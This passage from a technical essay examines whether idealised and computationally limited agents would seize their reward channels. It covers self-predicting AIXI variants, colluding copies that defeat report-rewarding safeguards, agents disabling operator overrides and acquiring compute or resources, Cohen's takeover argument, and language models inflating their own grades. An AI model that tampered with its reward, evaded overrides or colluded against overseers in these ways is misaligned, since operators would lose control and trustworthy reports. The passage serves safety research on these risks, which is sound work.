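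The guarantee also allows for a disaster along the way, because it compares the agent's strategy with the best one available after everything that has already happened. If the agent tampers and the operators cut its reward to 0 forever, every later strategy earns 0, so any strategy is a best reply. If it captures the channel for good and receives 1 forever, every strategy that doesn't disturb the captured channel is a best reply. In both cases the players have reached an equilibrium in the sense of the theorem, although the overseer may have lost everything it was guarding.

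## What changes when the agent must predict its own actions?

Reflective AIXI can foresee an anvil crushing another reflective AIXI's computer but not its own, because all the world-programs it considers take its actions as outside input. Agents in a related family drop this special treatment of their own actions and predict a single history that contains both their actions and their percepts. Evidence can then support or undermine a forecast such as "I will press left next."

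An agent can use self-prediction in its beliefs, its planning or both. It may learn from its own past actions and still plan as AIXI does, by maximizing over actions at every future step. Or it may choose only its present action and predict the later ones. The main theorems about these agents concern learning and equilibrium, so whether the agents seize their own reward has to be derived from their definitions.

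### Agents that forecast themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI's actions into its beliefs is to treat them like percepts. Theorists had usually assumed that this fails, without proving it, so Wyeth and Hutter studied the result, which they call joint AIXI. Its candidate programs print the whole history, actions included. After history *h* and action *aₜ*, it predicts the next percept *eₜ* with

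$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h\,a_t), \qquad w_i(h\,a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Each ν*ᵢ* is the probability distribution of one candidate program, and *wᵢ* is that program's starting weight. Unlike in AIXI, a program also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, including the one under consideration. Joint AIXI then plans every future action, as AIXI does.

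Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two sets of beliefs. The agent uses its percepts to update its beliefs about the environment, and its own actions to update its beliefs about which policy it might be running. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that from the next step on it will behave as it predicts. Wyeth describes it as a model of policy distillation, in which a system learns to imitate the results of its own planning.

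Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines joint beliefs with this one-step rule:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i\, r_i \;\Big|\; h\,a\Big]$$

The agent's expectation covers its own later actions as well as its later percepts. Its candidate programs can consult a reflective oracle, so the agent can predict its own policy. Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to be able to do this, because its choices are harder to compute than anything its candidate programs do.

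In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of such agents, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent and its environment together, and the agent uses both its actions and its percepts to update its beliefs about universes. The paper studies two main ways of choosing actions. An embedded best response plans every future action and ignores the agent's forecasts of itself. A *k*-step planner chooses the best sequence for the next *k* actions and relies on the agent's self-forecasts after that.

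| Agent | Beliefs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | One mixture over actions and percepts, without an oracle | Plans every future action |
| Self-AIXI | Separate mixtures over its policy and its environment | Chooses one action and forecasts the rest |
| Self-reflective AIXI | One mixture over actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle | Chooses one action and forecasts the rest |
| Embedded best response | One mixture over universes | Plans every future action |
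| *k*-step planner | One mixture over universes | Chooses *k* actions and forecasts the rest |

### Learning a world that obeys the agent

In the simplest world in Wyeth and Hutter's paper, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. A reward channel under the agent's full control behaves the same way, which makes this world relevant to the seizure argument.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn the copying rule. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps dropping below a fixed value less than 1, however long it has watched the rule hold. The probability it assigns to the whole reward sequence, given the actions, falls to 0. For AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive amount, because its candidate worlds include the copying world, which always predicts the reward correctly.

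The actions in this proof are adversarial, meaning the worst possible for the learner, and no program can compute their sequence. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce such a sequence.

Normalising the beliefs removes the failure in deterministic worlds. Joint AIXI's probabilities, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one. Normalising divides both numbers by their sum, 0.61, which raises the correct reward's probability to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this step, the beliefs eventually predict every deterministic world correctly, whatever the agent does. They think the result is unlikely to extend to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

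Together, the two theorems show that the unnormalised agent's missing confidence goes to receiving nothing at all, rather than to a different reward. Dividing by the total can bring the probability of the correct reward close to 1 only if the wrong reward already had almost no probability. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On that interpretation, the unnormalised agent would keep assigning probability to its own death even though its environment always responds.

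Having to predict its own actions is a weak obstacle to wireheading. Once the agent presses 1 at every step, its history is an endless run of ones, which a very short program can print. An agent with universal beliefs, like joint AIXI, learns to predict any computable sequence. Adversarial actions might delay the agent's discovery that it controls the channel, but they can't disrupt its predictions once it has captured the channel and always presses 1.

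With a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether the agent keeps joint or separate beliefs. Wyeth shows that the two agree up to a constant factor: each gives any history, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. This holds because each kind of belief includes the other among its hypotheses. If the fraction is one in a thousand, the total disagreement amounts to only about 10 bits of evidence, so over a million steps the two can differ greatly on only a few. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. A single decision about whether to tamper could still fall on one of the few steps where they differ.

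### Sink or swim

The one-step rule creates a problem that AIXI doesn't have. Wyeth illustrates it with an example suggested by a researcher who goes by Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink, and it would much rather stay put than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But an agent that isn't sure it will choose to swim may never jump, and so never find out whether it would.

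Seizing a reward channel can have the same structure. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 0.5 to the agent, and that seizure takes two steps, breaking into the channel and then taking control of it. A completed seizure is worth 1. An abandoned one is worth 0, because the operators discover the break-in and cut off the reward. If the agent expects to carry out the second step with probability *p*, then

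$$V(\text{start}) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad V(\text{work}) = 0.5$$

A one-step planner starts only if *p* is above 0.5. AIXI assumes it will take the best action at the second step, so it values starting at 1 and always starts. Joint AIXI and the embedded best response also always start, because they too plan the whole sequence. Self-predicting beliefs alone therefore don't prevent seizure here.

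The one-step planner's doubt is also mistaken. If it had somehow already broken in, it would compare 1 for finishing with 0 for giving up, and it would finish.

The more steps of a seizure the agent must forecast rather than plan, the more confident it must be that it will continue at each one. If a seizure takes ten steps and the agent expects to continue with probability *q* at each step it forecasts, a one-step planner forecasts nine steps and starts only if *q* is above about 0.93. A five-step planner forecasts five and needs *q* above about 0.87. A ten-step planner forecasts none, so it starts whatever *q* is.

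Doubt also holds the agent back less when abandoning the attempt after the first step loses little reward. If an abandoned attempt were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the agent would start whenever *p* was above one in six. If abandoning it lost no reward, any chance of finishing would be enough. A self-doubting agent might therefore avoid an open break-in but still collect spare energy or learn how the channel works, since these steps increase its reward or do no harm even if it never follows them up. An honest two-step project with the same payoffs has the same threshold, so an agent too unsure of itself to seize its reward may also be too unsure to do much useful work.

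An agent that seizes its reward channel would face the same difficulty in guarding it for thousands of steps. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and expects a 1% chance per step of neglecting its guard and losing the channel for good. It then expects about 99 units of reward from seizure and 500 from honest work, so it doesn't seize. But suppose it can spend 50 steps without reward building a lock that needs no upkeep, with a 1% chance at each step of giving up and ending with nothing. It would finish with probability 0.61 and then collect 950, for an expected total of about 575. An agent that distrusts its future self therefore has a reason to prefer defences that don't depend on its later actions.

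### Why trusting oneself isn't enough

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as the best planner if it is confident enough in the combination of the true world and its own policy. The true world is assumed to be deterministic, and the agent must give this combination a probability of at least 1 − δ. A small enough δ was meant to guarantee a reward within any chosen margin of the best possible.

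Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaced the agent's value estimates with a series of maxima, as though the agent expected to act well after any action. But its estimates for actions it doesn't take can be too low. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

In the seizure example, an agent can predict its own actions almost perfectly and still wrongly expect to give up after breaking in. Suppose its policy is never to start. The combination of the true world and that policy gives probability 0 to every history in which the agent breaks in. Even if the agent gives this combination 99.99% of its belief, its forecast of what would happen after a break-in comes entirely from the remaining 0.01%. If those hypotheses predict that it would give up, it doesn't start, and its belief that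 it never starts is correct.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI on the condition that, roughly, the agent's forecasts of itself don't become much worse after actions it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, apart perhaps from some exotic exceptions, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They show that for any fixed *k*, there is a computable world, and a choice of universal machine to set the starting weights, in which a *k*-step planner never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. The result covers Self-AIXI and holds even though the agent's beliefs include the true universe.

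One proposed remedy is to let *k* grow without limit as the agent ages, so that it converges to a near-best response without the extra condition. The agent would then stop doubting that it can finish a ten-step plan to seize its reward by the time it can plan ten steps ahead. Such an agent might behave well early in its life merely because it doesn't yet expect to finish a long plan.

### What the agent learns about itself

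Experience can strengthen the agent's doubt or remove it. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 40% probability to being bold and 60% to being timid. A bold agent starts a two-step seizure of its reward 10% of the time and always finishes. A timid agent starts one 1% of the time and finishes 20% of those it starts.

Under the one-step rule, the agent evaluates an action by what it would expect after learning that it had taken that action. Starting to seize its reward would be strong evidence that the agent is bold, raising the probability of boldness from 40% to 87% and the chance of finishing the seizure to about 90%. If honest work yields a reward of 0.95 per step, the agent still doesn't start the seizure.

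Each time the agent declines to seize its reward, it becomes slightly more convinced that it is timid. After 50 refusals, it estimates only a 24% chance of finishing an attempt. If the reward for honest work then falls to 0.5, it still doesn't seize its reward, although it would have done so at that level on the first day.

Ordinary work can undo this if the agent believes that the same trait governs honest plans and seizures. A bold agent is five times as likely as a timid one to finish a two-step plan, so finishing an honest plan is evidence that the agent is bold. One completed plan raises its expected chance of finishing a seizure to 38%, and a second raises it to 67%, which is enough for the agent to start. If the agent instead believes that it finishes honest plans but always gives up on tampering, completing honest plans doesn't change its prediction about the second step of a seizure.

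Accidents can also remove the doubt. Wyeth considers faults that give every action a fixed positive chance of happening at each step. If a program with the oracle can compute the agent's policy, the world and the faults, the agent's value estimates become accurate in the long run, and it eventually chooses nearly optimal actions. If a fault makes the robot break into its reward channel once every 100 steps on average, the robot soon reaches the second step of the job, finishes the job and learns that it can.

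An agent might settle the matter faster by reading its own source code, but Wyeth leaves open what would happen. If it became certain of its next decision, it would have to evaluate alternatives it knew it would never choose. With a reflective oracle, no finite history has a probability of exactly 0, so the calculation never breaks down. But as an action's probability approaches 0, its estimated value depends on increasingly strange hypotheses. An agent almost certain that it would never tamper with its reward might evaluate tampering by assuming that someone had hijacked its motors, which could make the estimated value very low or very high.

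### Evidence from one's own choices

An agent with joint beliefs can treat its own action as evidence about the world as well as about itself. Suppose the agent thinks its reward channel is equally likely to be open, so that tampering gives 1, or trapped, so that tampering gives 0. Honest work gives 0.6. AIXI values tampering at 0.5, so it works honestly. Now suppose careful designers set traps and build agents that tamper only 5% of the time, while careless designers leave the channel open and build agents that tamper 20% of the time. An agent with joint beliefs treats its own tampering as evidence of careless designers, which raises the probability of an open channel to 80%. It therefore values tampering at 0.8 and tampers.

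The correlation could also run the other way. If designers set traps mainly for agents prone to tampering, an agent's temptation to tamper would be evidence of a trap. In either case, the effect fades as the agent comes to know its own policy, because it learns nothing from an action it already expected. Self-AIXI doesn't reason this way, since it treats its actions as evidence only about itself.

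Meulemans and colleagues mainly study how these beliefs affect behavior when agents resemble one another. Their central example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better against any fixed move, so it is the standard game-theoretic choice. An agent that knows it faces a copy expects the copy to make the same move, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

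The agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not a copy of itself. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy, and defecting gains 1 against an unrelated player, whatever that player does.

An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from repeated play that the other player is its copy. Suppose two copies care only about the current round and start with a 20% belief that the other is a copy. Each thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an unrelated player would defect in all of the first two rounds, and a 0.2 probability that it would defect in all of the first three. After two rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight 0.2 against 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for an unrelated player, so both defect again. After three, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so both cooperate from then on. If they had thought there was a 0.3 probability that an unrelated player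 would defect forever, the copy hypothesis would always have had less weight.

A universal prior gives such similarity more weight, because a universe with two identical agents needs only about half as long a description as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint weight of an agent and an environment can exceed the product of their separate weights by any factor. They also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with its copy, but only by wrongly coming to believe that its own move causes the copy's.

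An embedded equilibrium describes stable behaviour among such agents. Each agent's policy must be its best reply, where the agent evaluates an action it would never take by considering what similar agents would do in a universe where it took that action. In a Nash equilibrium, the others' policies stay fixed when one agent deviates. Mutual cooperation between twins is therefore an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

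This changes when two agents would seize their reward together. In the plot between two reflective AIXIs, each agent gets 0.6 for working, 1 if both join the plot, and 0 if it joins alone. Both agents working was one of the three equilibria. But if an embedded agent thinks its partner will match its choice with probability *c*, it values joining at *c*, so it joins when *c* is above 0.6. If the agents are perfect copies, the only embedded equilibrium is for both to join, because an agent that considers joining expects its copy to join too.

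Similarity could also defeat the common safeguard of rewarding agents for reporting each other. Suppose that silence and reporting have the payoffs of cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Two unrelated plotters both report, but two agents that recognise each other as copies both stay silent. Copies compare only the two matching outcomes, so the operators could restore the incentive by raising each agent's payoff for mutual reporting above 2, the payoff for mutual silence. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that similarity among the many AI agents that share a foundation model could allow robust coordination with little communication, which would help agents with a plot as much as with a legitimate task.

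Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorems don't determine which of these outcomes to expect. In repeated games where agents know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, embedded agents whose beliefs include the true universe approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent replies optimally to beliefs that its experience never contradicts. If all the agents share the same beliefs, they approach an embedded equilibrium, which is a stronger condition. For general environments, where rewards are unknown, they also prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, so the definition allows both always seizing the reward and never touching it.

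### Faults, interruptions and endings

An agent that predicts its own actions can also predict that it will carry them out badly. Wyeth argues that self-reflective AIXI therefore handles such faults without modification. In the radioactive room example, the agent learns from its record how often it acts wrongly there, so it expects a reward of about 0.5 per step. It can get 0.7 elsewhere, so it stays out. It still assumes that the action it is choosing now will happen as chosen, so it overrates that one step but not the rest of its future.

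Wyeth finds that self-reflective AIXI still picks the best action when a fault occasionally replaces its chosen action with a random other one. When the outcome doesn't depend on its choice, every action is equally good. The agent does worse when a fault reliably reverses its choices. It keeps choosing left with the crossed levers, as ordinary AIXI does, whereas hardened AIXI learned to work around them. Wyeth considers this answer fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants when it has control.

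Operators can deter an agent that foresees being overridden. Suppose they stop 60% of two-step break-ins by overriding the agent between the steps, and self-reflective AIXI has learned this from interruptions to its other plans. It then expects to finish a seizure with probability 0.4, so it prefers honest work, which is worth 0.5. AIXI would ignore the overrides and start anyway. But if self-reflective AIXI could first disable the override and so reduce the risk to 10%, the seizure would be worth 0.9. Foreseeing interruption therefore also gives the agent a motive to protect its reward channel from whatever can override it.

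The motive extends to the agent's computer if the agent infers from small faults that a large one would permanently end its control. This inference is plausible but unproved, as it is for hardened AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to the reflective oracle that brings back an explicit estimate of the probability that the agent will cease to exist. Their "reflective universal inductor" answers questions about a single universal prediction, which averages over programs that can also consult the inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor leaves the probability of programs that never finish unassigned. Meulemans and colleagues suggest giving this probability to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. If designers give that ending a reward of 0, Martin and colleagues' result should apply again, and lowering every other reward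 below 0 would make the agent prefer its own end.

An agent that uses the inductor can ask it only a limited number of questions per action, which rules out exact planning over an unlimited future. At least at first, the agent has to plan a limited number of steps ahead, so it can have the same doubts as the swimmer.

### Where the goal sits

All of these agents still maximise a number that arrives in the percept, so Cohen's paper-and-camera test has the same result for them as for AIXI. Predicting its own actions affects whether an agent expects to succeed in seizing its reward, but doesn't affect whether it wants to.

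Wyeth has argued that avoiding wireheading depends on putting the reward model or utility function in the right place in the agent's world model, and sees this as a reason to work out a good embedded version of AIXI. In the camera example, the right place would be the number on the box, not the number that reaches the camera. Self-prediction adds the agent's own actions to the world model, but it doesn't identify which part of a candidate program represents the box. This is Soares's ontological identification problem again, and joint beliefs make it no easier.

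Wyeth suggests next testing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning between idealised agents of equal power, where one agent tries to satisfy the other's preferences and must infer them from the other's behaviour. This agent would gain nothing by falsifying a reward signal. It might still gain by manipulating the behaviour from which it infers the preferences, if it were designed to score itself by its later beliefs about them, as in Everitt and Hutter's example of a chess agent that forges evidence about its goal.

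## Does the argument hold for agents with limited computing power?

Limited computing power can weaken the reward-seizure argument, because an agent may want control of its reward channel and never work out how to get it. It can also strengthen the argument, because a machine that decides better with more processors has a reason to acquire them. AIXI has no such reason, since its formula already assumes unlimited computation. The two best-known theories of limited agents capture only the weakening effect, because they treat the limit as something outside the world that the agent can't change.

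### AIXI with a time limit

Hutter defined AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that limits programs to length *l* and to *t* computing steps per cycle. In each cycle, AIXI*tl* runs every admissible program within these limits. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total future reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could output any estimate of its own expected reward, so AIXI*tl* uses only programs that provably never overestimate it under AIXI's beliefs. It searches for the proofs once, before the first cycle, by checking every string of a set length. Hutter shows that AIXI*tl*'s own estimate is then at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof. Running all the programs multiplies the computation by up to 2 to the power of *l*, which is about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits, so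 AIXI*tl*, though computable, is useless in practice.

The reward is still part of the percept, so AIXI*tl* tampers whenever a tampering program makes the highest claim. Suppose that 100 cycles remain. An honest program has an expected reward of 60, and the highest claim that can be justified for it is 55. A program that seizes the reward channel has an expected reward of 90, but its highest justifiable claim is only 40. AIXI*tl* therefore follows the honest program, although AIXI would seize the channel. With a larger time limit, a claim of 70 might be justifiable for some program that seizes the channel, and AIXI*tl* would then follow that program.

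Seizing the reward may be harder to justify than doing the task. A program can avoid overstating a plan's value by simulating some of the possible worlds and counting the others as worth nothing. Worlds that contain only the task may run quickly. But a seizure yields reward only in worlds that also contain the camera and the operators, and these run slowly. Hutter notes, however, that a program can sometimes prove a high value without running the slow simulation.

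Cryptography shows how large the gap between AIXI and AIXI*tl* can be. Suppose a reward channel accepts only rewards digitally signed with a secret key. AIXI could forge the signature, because the public key determines the secret one and AIXI has unlimited computing time to work it out. Hutter makes this point about encrypted messages, and adds that no practical setup time would let AIXI*tl* factor the public key. A limited agent would therefore have to get the secret key from the people who hold it.

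Hutter writes that intelligent agents may manipulate their human teachers psychologically or threaten them. He is less worried about an agent hacking its reward directly, since this is "unlikely to increase its long-term survival", and he compares it to taking hard drugs. But AIXI maximizes reward, not survival, so the comparison holds only if the hack ends the agent's rewards early. That is most likely for an agent too weak to defend its reward channel afterwards.

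Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to behave more like AIXI as its limits grow, so the seizure argument would apply again with enough computing power. But AIXI*tl* would never try to get that computing power, because its time limit is a constant in its definition and none of the worlds it considers contains the machine that runs it. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI*tl* can neither predict nor control how its actions affect that machine.

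### The best program for a given machine

AIXI*tl* needs far more computation than the programs it chooses between. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoided this by asking for the best program that a particular machine can run. Their example is chess under tournament rules. A player that always finds the perfect move is useless if it loses on time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results against a given set of opponents. They call such a program bounded-optimal:

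$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛 with the subscript *M* is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is the average utility of running program *l* on *M* across the environments **E**. The program must act in time, so a slow program loses utility.

Russell and Subramanian analyze simple cases where a program consists of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best procedure is the one with the highest quality after that deduction. Suppose that a routine procedure finds an action worth 0.6 in one second, while a search for a way to seize the reward takes 50 seconds and finds an action worth 1. If the deduction is 0.01 per second, the routine is worth 0.59 and the seizure 0.50, so the agent does its routine work.

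On a machine ten times faster, the seizure takes five seconds and is worth 0.95, so the best program seizes the reward. A machine only 23% faster is enough to change the choice. With a fixed deadline of 20 seconds, the original machine can't complete the search, whatever the seizure is worth.

These numbers are based on the assumption that utility is the reward the agent receives. Russell and Subramanian instead define utility on the states of the world. They treat it as the designer's standard for judging the program, and the program need not represent it. If utility measured correctly sorted letters, as in their mail-sorting example, a program that seized a reward signal and stopped sorting would score badly. In this respect, bounded optimality gives the same answer as space-time embedded intelligence.

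The faster machine is worth 0.36 more per decision, but a bounded-optimal program can't act on this because the definition of bounded optimality holds *M* fixed. Orseau and Ring combined Russell's approach with universal beliefs and let the agent rewrite its own code. Each rewrite must stay within the same time and memory limits, so the agent can look for more efficient code but not for more hardware. Acquiring a computer can be a way to think faster only when the world itself runs the agent, as in their final equation.

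### Which of Cohen's assumptions can a limited agent fail?

Cohen's argument from the paper and the camera applies to "sufficiently advanced" agents, which the follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defines as agents that could take over the world if they wanted to. Cohen does not expect merely human-level AI to be an existential danger, except by helping to create something more advanced.

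In the essay, Cohen also estimates how likely each of the six assumptions is to fail for some share of the very advanced agents that people might run without trying to avoid the danger. Cohen deliberately leans towards optimism in these estimates.

| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's probability that at least this share fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses as well as a person | 5% | 10% |
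| 2. Plans rationally and values information | 40% | 40% |
| 3. Has no large bias against the sensor hypothesis | 35% | 25% |
| 4. Can test the hypotheses cheaply | 30% | 30% |
| 5. Has some way to take control | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Can beat a weaker player | 1% | 5% |

For weaker agents, limited computation affects some of the assumptions much more than others.

Forming the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera reads is probably the easiest step. Cohen argues that an agent can't outperform a human therapist unless it can guess the causes of a patient's depression at least as well as a person can. A very small agent may have no concept of a camera or a reward channel. But ordinary people understand the hypothesis, so an agent doesn't need superhuman intelligence to think of it.

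Developers can deliberately build agents that don't plan rationally. Cohen mentions quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions in some trusted set instead of taking the best one. Developers also often keep a learning agent close to human behaviour because this works well while the agent is weaker than people. Cohen expects the practice to become much less useful once agents surpass people, so its protection would weaken as the danger grows.

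A limit on the length of world-models could bias an agent against the sensor hypothesis. If the sensor model is longer than the longest model the agent can handle, the agent gives it no weight. An agent that searches for useful protein structures inside a small simulated world might be in this position. But Cohen expects most advanced agents to start from pre-trained models of the real world. These would already include cameras, computers and people, so even modest computing power may be enough for the agent to consider the sensor hypothesis.

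Limited computation matters more for testing the hypothesis. Cohen points out that the "cost" of a test means the cost of the least costly way to do it, which an agent must search a vast space to find. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is a low-cost test and the agent examines 100 random plans per step. It has about a 10% chance of finding one at each step, and a 99.3% chance within 50 steps. If only one plan in a billion is a low-cost test, its chance over 10,000 steps is about 0.1%. Limited computing power thus only briefly delays an agent from finding an easy test, but may keep it from ever finding a difficult one. An agent that stops learning when its designers deploy it can't learn from a test, though Cohen expects few developers to give up continued learning.

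Assumption 5 says that a way of taking control probably exists. That is enough for the argument to apply to AIXI, but not to an agent that may fail to find it. Cohen proposes making the assumption false by sealing the agent and a human operator in a room and ending the episode if anyone threatens the seal. This removes routes to control instead of relying on the agent to miss them, so it should hold up better as computing power increases.

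Outplaying people is the hardest step, and Cohen declines to say whether "merely Einstein-level agents" could do it. But a limited agent might not have to do it alone. Cohen describes an agent that gets someone to run a helper agent, whose job is to gain power and secure the first agent's reward. Switching off the first agent would then not stop the plan. An agent that could start a program more capable than itself would satisfy assumption 6 indirectly, provided that the program kept working to secure the first agent's reward, which is not easy to guarantee.

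### Would a limited agent seek more computing power?

Cohen's helper shows one way a limited agent could use extra computers. Wyeth suggested that a machine that approximates hardened AIXI may also seek more computing power after an upgrade, because it may mistake its earlier, cruder choices for corrupted actions and try to prevent more of them. Wyeth could not prove this, because the successive approximations might not converge smoothly.

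Whether the conjecture holds seems to depend on how the agent reviews its past. Suppose it recomputes old decisions with the same procedure and the same amount of computation that it uses for new ones. After an upgrade, it finds that 20% of the actions it took on the old computer were wrong. The actions it took on the present computer all match the recomputed ones, because the same procedure gives the same answers. If each wrong action loses one unit of reward and 10,000 steps remain, the agent would give up as much as 2,000 units to avoid going back to the old computer, but it has no evidence that a better computer than its present one would help.

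Now suppose the agent uses spare time to think about old decisions for longer than it could when it made them. It may find that 5% of its recent actions were also wrong, although nobody has changed its hardware. The faults then appear to be ongoing and rarer on faster computers. Removing them all would be worth up to 500 units, so the agent has a reason to seek an upgrade.

Wyeth has also accepted that an agent may find improvements to its hardware harder to understand than damage. An agent can estimate the effect of losing half its computer by giving itself half the time on some decisions. To find out what it would do with a computer a hundred times larger, it would have to run its procedure for a hundred times as long, which it can do only for a few decisions. A series of upgrades, in which each improved version designs the next, is even harder to predict. The agent could extrapolate from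 past improvements, but only roughly. Such an agent may therefore protect the computing power it has more reliably than it seeks more, and whether it would seek more at all remains an open question.

### An agent smaller than its world

A designer sets the computing limits of AIXI*tl* and bounded-optimal agents. In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the limit comes from the environment, which can run any computation, including the agent. Designers can make the agent larger, but the environment always has more capacity than any agent it contains. Lewandowski and colleagues contrast this with AIXI, whose computation is unlimited, and with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a growing agent can eventually exceed the capacity of a small environment. They prove that for any agent in their model, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce.

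The proof is about capacity, and the paper's objective is interactivity rather than reward. But the structure of the environment limits how well any agent can guard a reward. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, so a cell's state *k* steps from now depends on a square of (2*k* + 1)² cells.

Suppose an agent made of 100 by 100 cells wants to predict a single reward cell exactly. Even if it used all 10,000 of its cells as memory, it could predict only 49 steps ahead, which requires storing a square of 9,801 cells. Predicting 1,000 steps ahead would require about four million. If the surroundings have a regular pattern, a short description may replace the full list of cells, but an agent in a disorderly world can't be certain what will reach its reward cell.

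An agent with limited computing power could compensate by making its surroundings simpler. If it cleared every cell within 1,000 steps of the reward cell, nothing from outside could reach that cell during that time, and the agent would hardly have to predict anything. This would require control of about four million cells, so limited computing power could give the agent a stronger reason than AIXI has to gather resources. It would do this only if it could clear that much space and expected to gain more than it lost by doing so.

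Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that maximises their practical measure of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. By contrast, a reward-seeking agent that has captured a reward cell and found a working defence could stop learning without losing reward, as long as the threats stay the same. If the world is larger than the agent and keeps producing new threats, the agent would have to continue learning to keep its defence up to date.

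### Language models that grade themselves

Trained neural networks are the most practical limited agents to test. David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting tested them in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, which begins with a condition under which an agent does better by tampering than by working. Their agent acts in a partially observable decision process, so it sees observations rather than the true state of the world. Its reward depends only on these observations and lies between 0 and 1.

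Suppose that one action always produces an observed reward of 1, that it is available in every state, and that no ordinary action earns more than *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Africa and Ting prove that the tampering action is then best in every state:

$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\ge\; 1 - r \;>\; 0$$

*Q*\* is the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, *a* with the subscript *w* is the tampering action, and *a* is any ordinary action. Tampering forever earns the largest possible total. An ordinary step earns at most *r*, and later steps can't earn more than tampering would, so the agent loses at least 1 − *r* by taking it. If *r* is 0.6, each ordinary step loses at least 0.4. The proof is short because the tampering action is always available. Nobody can switch the channel off or punish the agent, so it never needs to act to keep that option open.

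To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, a standard reinforcement learning method made outputs more likely if they had earned more reward than the recent average and less likely if they had earned less.

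| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score | Llama's reward and score both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | The external score | Grades exceed scores by about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Grades exceed scores by about 0.92 |

When the grade set the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its score was only about 0.05. The Honest condition is the important comparison because it uses the same instructions and two steps as Selfgrade. Control of the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. The rest is overconfidence that the models showed even when inflating their grades earned them nothing. Some of that overconfidence may come from the scale, since a good summary can share few words with the reference and still deserve a high grade.

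Models inflated their grades less when the right answer was clear. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.20 on film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can wirehead and still do its task. The agent in the delusion box can also do both, since it can program the box and make an ordinary move in a single action.

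The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning, even in small models, learns to exploit an open reward channel, but it is weak evidence about planners. The training method makes high grades more common because they bring reward, and this would happen even if the model had no concept of reward. AIXI would tamper because it had worked out the consequences. Africa and Ting also gave the models the tampering action, so the models did not have to form Cohen's sensor hypothesis, find an easy test or get past anyone. No operator could take the channel back, so the results don't show whether the models would protect it or gather resources.

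Later experiments show why a trained model can differ from an ideal planner with the same reward. According to Metoyer, the agents in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) exploited badly specified goals in text versions of the AI safety gridworlds, which are simple test environments. Reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging exploration did not solve this, because weak encouragement had no effect and strong encouragement made training unstable.

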